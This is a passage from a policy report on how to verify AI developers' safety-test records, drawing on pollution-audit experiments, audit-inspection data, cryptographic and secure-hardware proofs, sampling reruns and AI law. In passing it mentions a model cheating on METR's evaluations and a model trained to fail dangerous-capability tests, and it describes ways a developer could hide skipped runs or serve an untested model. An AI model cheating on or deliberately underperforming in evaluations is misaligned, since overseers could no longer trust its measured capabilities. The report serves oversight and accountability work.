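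The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and many were still over the limit. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. When it found a factory polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest report.

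The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They warned that the effect might weaken after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Which part of the package mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses. Factories under the new system received all of them, and the sample was too small to test each one on its own.

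Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. An auditor who received more money but faced no back-checks could simply keep it. Back-checks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still get work. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

The evidence about two of the parts, bonuses and back-checks, is weaker. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The researchers introduced the bonuses for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system if someone had recently back-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised they could be checked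 again.

Simple arithmetic shows why rechecking only one reading in five can still be a serious threat. If an auditor falsifies $k$ reports and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is

$$1 - 0.8^k$$

The chance that at least one false report is checked is 20% for an auditor who files one, 67% for an auditor who files five and 96% for an auditor who files fifteen. An auditor who lies routinely will therefore almost certainly have a false report checked, but one who lies only once will probably get away with it.

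### Why did extra inspections achieve so little?

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on inspections by the regulator's own staff (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required that the extra visits be assigned randomly, but compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suggested that the extra visits had gone to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

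Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 factories in 100 pollute so badly that the regulator would cut off their power. Ten random visits would reach an average of 0.5 of these factories, and most of the visits would find either nothing wrong or a violation for which the regulator would only send a letter. An inspector who knew roughly where to look might reach three or four of the worst polluters in the same number of visits.

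Even so, the regulator had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. That fits the audit experiment, which improved this information without increasing the number of audits.

Random checks are still useful because they can show how often auditors misreport, which targeted checks can't, and because they prevent anyone from knowing that a particular report won't be checked. Someone checking an AI developer might therefore examine every test that precedes a major release and a random selection of the rest.

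### Payment, competition and the end of the day

Several studies have looked for patterns in inspections that were already taking place. They cover many more inspections than the Gujarat experiments, but nobody assigned the inspectors at random, so other differences could explain some of the results.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. The payment result agrees with the result from Gujarat, but factories that pay for their own audits may actually have fewer violations than the others.

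Competition between inspectors can also encourage leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers who want a pass have little use for a stricter test, so competition rewards leniency. The same could happen if AI developers could choose among many evaluators.

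Even honest inspectors may report less because they are tired or want to go home. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, examined about 12,000 food-safety inspections in three American states. Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth visit would produce about 11% fewer citations than the first. Inspectors also cited fewer violations when a visit risked running past their usual finishing time, and more when they had just come from a place with poor compliance.

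### Do surprise visits find more?

The advance warnings at Upper Big Branch and the PIP factory suggest that surprise visits would improve inspection. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether they would, because all the audits were announced and all the back-checks were surprises.

In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. The rates at which inspectors found hospitals breaking the standards differed by less than one percentage point, well within the range of chance.

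Surprise inspections probably help most when the inspected company can quickly change what the inspector will see, though one trial in hospitals can't establish that. A mine can change its ventilation in minutes, while hospitals may be unable to change much in the weeks before an inspection, or may have little they want to hide. An AI developer could remove an awkward document from a folder overnight, though it could not easily retrain a model in that time.

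### What inspecting the auditors reveals

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest American audit firms every year. Its staff choose some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence when they signed their opinion on a company's accounts and financial controls. If not, the PCAOB reports a Part I.A deficiency. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

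| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Results are often worse elsewhere. The deficiency rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected was 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Even experienced auditors overseen by a statutory regulator often sign opinions without enough evidence.

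None of these figures is a fraud rate. An audit could be deficient because the auditor accepted a company's list of stock without checking the warehouse, even if every item on the list was there. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents auditors, counted 312 inspected audits at the six firms in 2025. About 13% were deficient, but the inspected audits led to only one restatement, a formal correction of a company's published accounts.

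The PCAOB also chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, and only some at random, so the share of deficient audits could be lower among all of a firm's audits than among those inspected. But inspectors looking for missing evidence could overlook well-forged evidence. The PCAOB's disciplinary cases are a separate count and don't measure fraud either. There were 37 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

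The recent improvement could mean that auditors are doing better work or that inspectors have become more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical, calculating that the four largest firms would have had a rate of 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, about twice the 8% that the PCAOB reported. Random variation would produce the latest fall only about once in 14,000 times, though a change in how inspectors chose the audits might also explain it.

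The inspections took place while the PCAOB was under political pressure. Its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, Canadian Accountant reports. Audit firms can challenge findings in a draft report, and the board can change them before publication. The draft is never made public, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the board removed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post calls such intervention plausible but acknowledges that this is speculation. The PCAOB could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of findings it drops after a challenge, if the law allowed it.

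### What could work for AI evaluations?

The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat package as a whole, but some of its parts would be hard to use with AI evaluators.

| Change | Evidence that it helps | Main difficulty with AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together | Randomised experiment; large effect on reporting | Few evaluators to assign, and often no agreed measurement to repeat |
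| Accuracy bonuses alone | Timing of a change within that experiment | They may reward agreement with the back-checker |
| More inspections at random | Randomised experiment; small effect on compliance | They use up scarce evaluators |
| Surprise visits | Randomised trial in hospitals; no detectable difference | Developers control entry to their systems |
| Changing who pays, without the rest of the package | Correlation | The developer can still choose who gets access |
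| Rotating inspectors | Correlation | A new evaluator must learn the developer's systems |
| Limiting competition for clients | Correlation | Developers choose their evaluators |
| Shorter inspection days | Correlation | Evaluators often have little time on site |
| Inspecting the auditors | Trends in deficiency rates | No agreed standard for sufficient evidence |

Random assignment requires a pool of qualified evaluators who can replace one another. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat. Only a handful of organisations now evaluate frontier models from inside a developer, and they do different work. Goodfire, for example, could not easily take over a biology test from SecureBio. A developer might also have good reason to reject an evaluator that was working for a rival. METR already takes no fee from developers, which resembles central payment, but developers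 still choose it, whereas the factories in Gujarat lost control of both the choice and the payment.

Back-checks and bonuses also depend on agreement about how to measure. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. If a back-checker counted cheating as success and an honest evaluator counted it as failure, the evaluator would look extremely inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy would then encourage evaluators to copy the back-checker's method, whether or not it was right.

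AI evaluators have one advantage over pollution auditors in that a saved checkpoint stays the same, while pollution can change between an audit and a back-check. Any difference between two evaluators' results would therefore have to come from chance or their methods.

Back-checks are easier still when the question is whether a test took place, when, and on which version, because two competent people reading the same time stamp should agree on the date. But if a developer runs only four scheduled tests a year, the checker should look at all four, because a 20% sample would leave a 41% chance that nobody checked any of them.

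A verifier should start from the list of tests that were due, because back-checking submitted reports won't reveal tests that nobody reported. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the factories filed no audit. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, and others risked a penalty. The new system made the submitted reports much more truthful but had no clear effect on how many factories filed.

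## Can a test record be proved without handing over the model?

A developer can prove some things about a safety test without letting anyone copy the model. It can easily prove that a record hasn't changed since a certain date by using a short digital fingerprint of the record and a trusted timestamp. Secure hardware and newer cryptographic methods can also prove that a particular model produced a particular score. These methods work on a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). But they are prototypes, and no developer appears to have used one for a scheduled safety test.

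### Fixing a record with a fingerprint and a date

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret document, which cryptographers call a commitment. This doesn't reveal the document, and the developer can't swap in a different one later.

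For a biology test in March, the process could work like this:

1. Staff write the test plan, including the questions, the number of runs and the score that would worry them, and save the checkpoint.
2. They add a long random string to the plan, then compute one hash for the plan and another for the checkpoint.
3. They send both hashes to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result.
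4. After the test, they do the same with the transcripts, the grading code and the list of runs.
5. A year later, an auditor reads the plan under a confidentiality agreement, computes its hash herself and compares it with the timestamped one. She can watch the developer's own machine compute the checkpoint's hash, so the model never leaves the building.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing a file's contents from its hash. Without it, if a file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched. Hashing is also quick. An 800-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 13 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

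If the plan matches a hash timestamped 1 March, the developer can't have changed its threshold after seeing a score in April. A timestamped hash of TEPCO's original English report would likewise have exposed any later edit.

A timestamp shows only the latest date on which a test could have taken place. Transcripts with a March timestamp could come from a test two years earlier. The developer can rule this out by using information nobody could have known sooner, for example by ordering the questions with a public random number released on 1 March. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses a public source of random numbers in a similar way, to fix the order of a model's training data.

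Staff could still invent the answers. A false transcript also has a valid hash, so a commitment cannot prove that the test took place.

### Running the test inside a sealed computer

Secure hardware can provide evidence that the test ran. Some processors can set aside an encrypted area, or enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a hash of the software running inside, using a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

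In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a test that runs inside a secure enclave. The developer and the auditor first check the chip's signature and confirm that the enclave is running software they both accept. The developer then sends the enclave an encrypted copy of the model, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code. Neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log.

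This protects the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer that never sees the questions can't train its model to do well, or badly, on them.

The prototype ran a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). A test with 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

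Schnabl and colleagues report that using an enclave costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but this matches their figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They price the enclave at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU at $0.12, which would make the enclave about 48 times as expensive. Even so, the 500-question test would cost less than $6.

Accuracy is a bigger concern. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU. A similar drop on a test of dangerous knowledge would make a model look safer than it is. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to remove the need for compression on models this small and to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times. When they wrote, though, a single model could not run across several secure GPUs, which would rule out most frontier models.

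Everyone must also trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found attacks on several systems of this kind. Running the test on two makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a leak from either could expose the model.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets a developer convince anyone that a model gives a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the model's weights.

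The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. To answer a question, the model performs billions of additions and multiplications, and the proving program expresses them as equations that must all hold. It then combines the equations into polynomials so that one false step changes their values at almost every point, so the checker needs to test only a few random points.

In a simplified version, two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If the checker picks one of $N$ possible points at random, then

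$$\text{chance of accepting a false proof} \le \frac{d}{N}$$

With a degree of one million and $10^{37}$ possible points, that chance is at most one in $10^{31}$. Real systems are more elaborate and add random masking so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

The developer proves a test score by proving each answer and then proving that it added up the marks correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a direct version of this, in which the auditor knows the model's design, the test text, the commitment and the claimed result, but not the weights.

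### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for a frontier model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took 46 minutes to prove the computation of one token by a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proofs for a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days if made one after another, although a developer could make many at once.

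Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved facts about training as well as testing, for small models that classify images or recommend films. Their audits cost between $0.42 and $8,456. They noted that even the most expensive cost less than 0.1% as much as the average financial audit of a large American company, which they put at $13 million. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because a financial audit covers a whole company, while each of their audits answered one question about a small model.

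In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That was out of date by November, because Anthropic and outside collaborators had published FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, after a one-time preparation of about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

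In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved replies from a 32-billion-parameter model. Each 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The table compares both systems with the 2024 attempt and zkLLM, an older system measured in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

| Model | Time to make the proof | Compared with running the model | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
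| nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for 1 token | Not reported | Yes |
| A model with 7 billion parameters, using zkLLM | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, working in batches | 72 to 94 times | Yes |

These figures come from different machines and set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to run on a model with 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the figure in the table.

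At FlashProve's speed, a developer could prove a multiple-choice test with 500 questions of about 1,000 tokens each in under an hour and a half on one GPU. An auditor would need about two and a half hours to check the proofs. Those times are practical, but FlashProve cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time. Many of the most important safety tests give a model tools and let it work for hours, producing far more text than that.

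### The model in the proof differs from the one people use

A more basic limitation is that FlashProve covers only a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Developers usually run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers as it goes, and let the model choose among likely tokens partly at random.

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. Solberg notes that the two versions' top choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If those differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match at every position.

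A developer could avoid the mismatch by running its safety test on the whole-number version, but it would then have to show that this version was as capable as the original. On a general-knowledge test, Solberg's whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for dangerous abilities.

Solberg's system covers random choice and longer texts, but its proofs reveal some information about the weights. He estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

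Other methods give weaker guarantees but need less computation or work with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the developer commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and reveals only a random selection. The commitment took them 5.8 milliseconds. One check could easily miss a small change, so the method suits an auditor who can check often. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a method that checks random parts of a floating-point calculation and allows for rounding. Under the method's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

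### Re-running a sample of tests

An auditor who can use the saved checkpoints may not need a cryptographic proof. She can pick some records at random, run those tests again and compare the results. If a share $f$ of the records is false and she checks $n$ of them, her chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% are false, she needs to check 299 for the same chance. These figures assume a large collection of records and checks that always give the right answer.

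Neither assumption is safe. If a developer has only 40 test records from the past year and two are false, the auditor would have to rerun 31 of the tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. Sampling is more useful within a large test, where checking 59 answers could reveal that staff had altered 5% of a 10,000-answer log.

Checks on individual answers are unreliable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Solberg explains that floating-point results can change with the software, the number of requests a machine processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. One different token can then change the rest of the answer. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, 80% of reruns will not match a genuine record of a correct answer.

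The auditor could compare overall scores instead, but they vary too. For the developer with 50 laboratory questions, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\times 5.7 \approx 8.0$$

so two honest scores could easily be up to 16 points apart. A recorded score of 14% and a rerun of 26% would give her no strong reason to suspect anything. Even if she ran the test 20 times and took the average, she would have to allow a gap of about 11 points, because she can't remove the luck in the developer's original run. With 500 questions, a single rerun would narrow the margin to about 5 points.

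Honest developers also face false alarms. If the auditor flags every record outside a 95% margin, she will wrongly flag about one genuine record in 20. Across 59 genuine records, she would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. She could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more false records. If she missed half the false records, she would need 119 checks instead of 59.

Developers could make reruns much more informative by saving the exact software, the settings and the random seed, a number that lets a computer repeat the same random choices. Song describes methods that compare both the model's answers and traces of its internal calculations. These methods require the weights, the full text and the seed. An ordinary customer doesn't have these, but an auditor at the developer's office could use them.

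### What each method can settle

None of the four methods settles all five checks.

| Check | Timestamped hash | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Rerunning the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | No | Yes, for the run in the enclave | It shows that the model gives these answers, though the developer may have computed them later | No, but it can expose invented results |
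| When? | Gives the latest possible date | Gives the latest possible date if the public log is dated | Only with a timestamp | No |
| On which version? | Prevents a later substitution | Yes | Yes | Supports the record if the results match |
| With what method and result? | Prevents later changes | Yes | Yes, for the steps it covers | Tests the result, within a margin |
| Does the conclusion follow? | No | No | No | No |

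A valid proof of a test score also doesn't establish that customers are using the tested model. A company could adjust one model to be safe, prove its score and then serve a different one, a danger South and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen case. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove that its later replies came from the tested model, or at least those replies that customers challenge. FlashProve and the enclave design both allow for this, but UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* relays a TechCrunch report that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to introduce FlashProve. The company could also change the safety filters around a model without changing the model itself.

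A proof also can't reveal runs that the developer left out. Staff could run the evaluation several times and commit only to the lowest score, and the proof would still be valid. Secure hardware doesn't prevent this, because staff could do trial runs on an ordinary computer first. A timestamped plan helps only if staff made it before the first run.

A proof of a test result does not show that the test was good. It is equally valid whether staff spent ten minutes or ten weeks on elicitation. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, and that a company could train a model specifically to do well on a known test. For dangerous abilities, a company would have the opposite incentive and might train its model to fail, and its proof of the low score would still be valid.

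### Is it easier to let an auditor in?

At present, a developer can usually answer more questions at lower cost by letting an auditor in. The auditor can ask why a run is missing, look for it in the computing records and judge whether staff seriously tried to elicit the model's capabilities. She can do this for a model of any size, without slowing it down. Anthropic already gives METR's embedded team much of the access this would require.

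An outside auditor's findings depend on trust. Readers must believe that she was competent and independent, and the developer must believe that she will keep its secrets. A cryptographic proof requires much less trust, and anyone can recheck it later. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits done on request, where the checker wants to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can recheck. For large volumes of live requests, it recommends secure hardware or sampling.

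A foreign government might therefore want a proof if it distrusted a developer's chosen auditor and could not send its own. For most other audits, the extra expense is hard to justify while the technology is so new. FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research prototype. The team used formal verification software to prove the mathematical protocol correct, but that guarantee doesn't automatically cover the fast program people would normally use to check proofs.

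By contrast, any developer could start using timestamped hashes immediately, alongside ordinary audits. They would supply a small part of what the higher assurance levels require, namely evidence that the company could not have altered without detection. But a developer cannot timestamp records retroactively. If it waits until an auditor arrives to start, the auditor will be able to detect only changes made after that day.

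## What does the law require, and what can regulators check?

A developer that knowingly makes a false claim that it tests its models every quarter is probably breaking California law, at least if the tests concern catastrophic risks. The state would have trouble proving it, because the law doesn't require developers to keep their test logs. Regulators in the European Union can demand records and examine the model, but have had those powers only since August 2026. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its statements about how it controlled and monitored its tests, and that case may reveal more than any voluntary review has.

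### When a voluntary schedule becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's main law on frontier models. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law's heaviest duties apply to companies that have used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

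Under SB 53, each covered developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, update it every year. The law doesn't set how often developers must test. But if a developer commits in its framework to biological tests every three months, missing a round could be a breach of the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can bring the case.

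The developer can still change the promise. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so it could drop quarterly testing on 1 April and tell the public on 30 April. It also decides which promises go into the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and still treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a deadline in the policy is not automatically a legal duty.

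SB 53's broader rule against false statements prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule would not cover a claim about testing a chatbot for rudeness, but it would almost certainly cover a claim about testing for biological weapons risks.

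The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a chief executive announces that her company tested for biological risk every quarter, but staff had skipped the March test. If she knew, the company probably broke the law. If the testing team had assured her the test took place, the company might have a defence, much as Boeing's quality inspector could honestly sign off work after seeing a signature for every earlier step.

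As with Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview, an early dispute over OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 depended on what the company's own words meant. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards that the company had not applied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and said it was "confident in our compliance".

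### What California learns, and from whom

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments and describes how far they used outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. That information would help an investigator see what the public version left out, but not find transcripts, excluded runs or computing records that never went into the report.

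The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They can choose a different interval if it is reasonable and they tell the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Like Anthropic's Risk Reports, they are due on a schedule, but SB 53 doesn't limit how old the tests behind them can be.

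Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Such an employee could tell the attorney general if she knew that a test in the framework the law requires from her company had never happened. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people she can tell, so she would have much less protection if she told METR or Apollo instead.

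### What Europe adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them and document the results. The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses such a risk. These duties began in August 2025. A code of practice fills in the details, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
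|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Only as the developer's framework promises | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Duty to keep records | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Technical documentation; signatories keep theirs for at least ten years |
| Duty to publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | Under the code, summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
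| Outside audit | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Under the code, outside evaluation with some exceptions |
| Penalty for a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation | For misleading information given to the Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the code, the developer chooses the outside evaluator. It can do without one if the model is similar to another that is already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception is reasonable while so few qualified evaluators exist, but it might also cover a developer whose unattractive terms kept qualified evaluators from applying.

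Under the code, signatories also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If staff had altered 5% of the answers, five random samples would include an altered answer only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 59 samples would raise the chance to about 95%, but an official would still have to recognise the altered answer. The developer also chooses the samples, so the official would have to trust that the choice was random.

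### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can ultimately order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

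The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the experts, and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. A voluntary evaluator like METR can only report the refusal. The Commission could ask for the date of every biological test in the past year, then request the approval records and compare the two.

The Commission would learn less about the past by rerunning the tests, for the reasons that apply to any auditor. The public may not learn what the Commission finds, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. If a confidential inquiry found that a developer had run four tests, all on time, only the Commission would be reassured.

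The size of the penalty also matters. A developer considering a lie might compare what it would gain with the expected fine,

$$\text{expected fine} = p \times F$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is the fine. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose $20 million by delaying a release to finish a missed test, and has a 10% chance of getting caught if it lies. One maximum fine under SB 53 gives an expected cost of $100,000. The European maximum would be $600 million, for an expected cost of $60 million. The company would gain from the lie in California and lose from it in Europe.

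These numbers are invented. A real fine could be far below the maximum, but California could also fine the company for several violations, and a company caught lying about safety would lose more than the fine. Even so, SB 53's penalties look weak for a company of this size unless the attorney general has a good chance of discovering the lie.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks.

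New York's law will be stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. An office with permanent staff could notice a missing document without waiting for an accident or a tip.

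Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits are a good time to check a testing schedule, because the auditor can compare every test due since the last audit with the records of completed tests. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the results will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California will have a voluntary scheme for outside checks on AI systems from 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the "independent verification organizations" that assess the systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess.

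The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious draft from January that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined two kinds of audit, one of which would check whether an AI system complied with state law. Such an audit could have covered compliance with SB 53, including whether a developer had followed the testing schedule in its own framework.

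A careful developer may want a verifier's approval to show customers, but a developer that has missed its tests can decline to take part, so the companies that most need checking may be the least likely to volunteer. The 2025 version of a second Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the same agency before carrying out audits under state law, and would have let anyone report an auditor for misconduct.

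### Should developers choose their own auditors?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If a company cancelled its audit, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord, but it could still face legal action under other laws if it falsely told the public that an audit had taken place.

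In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a firmer federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, verifiers licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a breach or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and participating states' attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Fathom is an advocacy group with a clear interest in this approach, and California Senate analysts list it as the source of SB 813.

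Anthropic and OpenAI have each published proposals that differ on who should control the auditor. According to Fathom, OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor, with CAISI setting only the method. Anthropic proposes licences, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It would also let the government block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI would give the government an advisory role.

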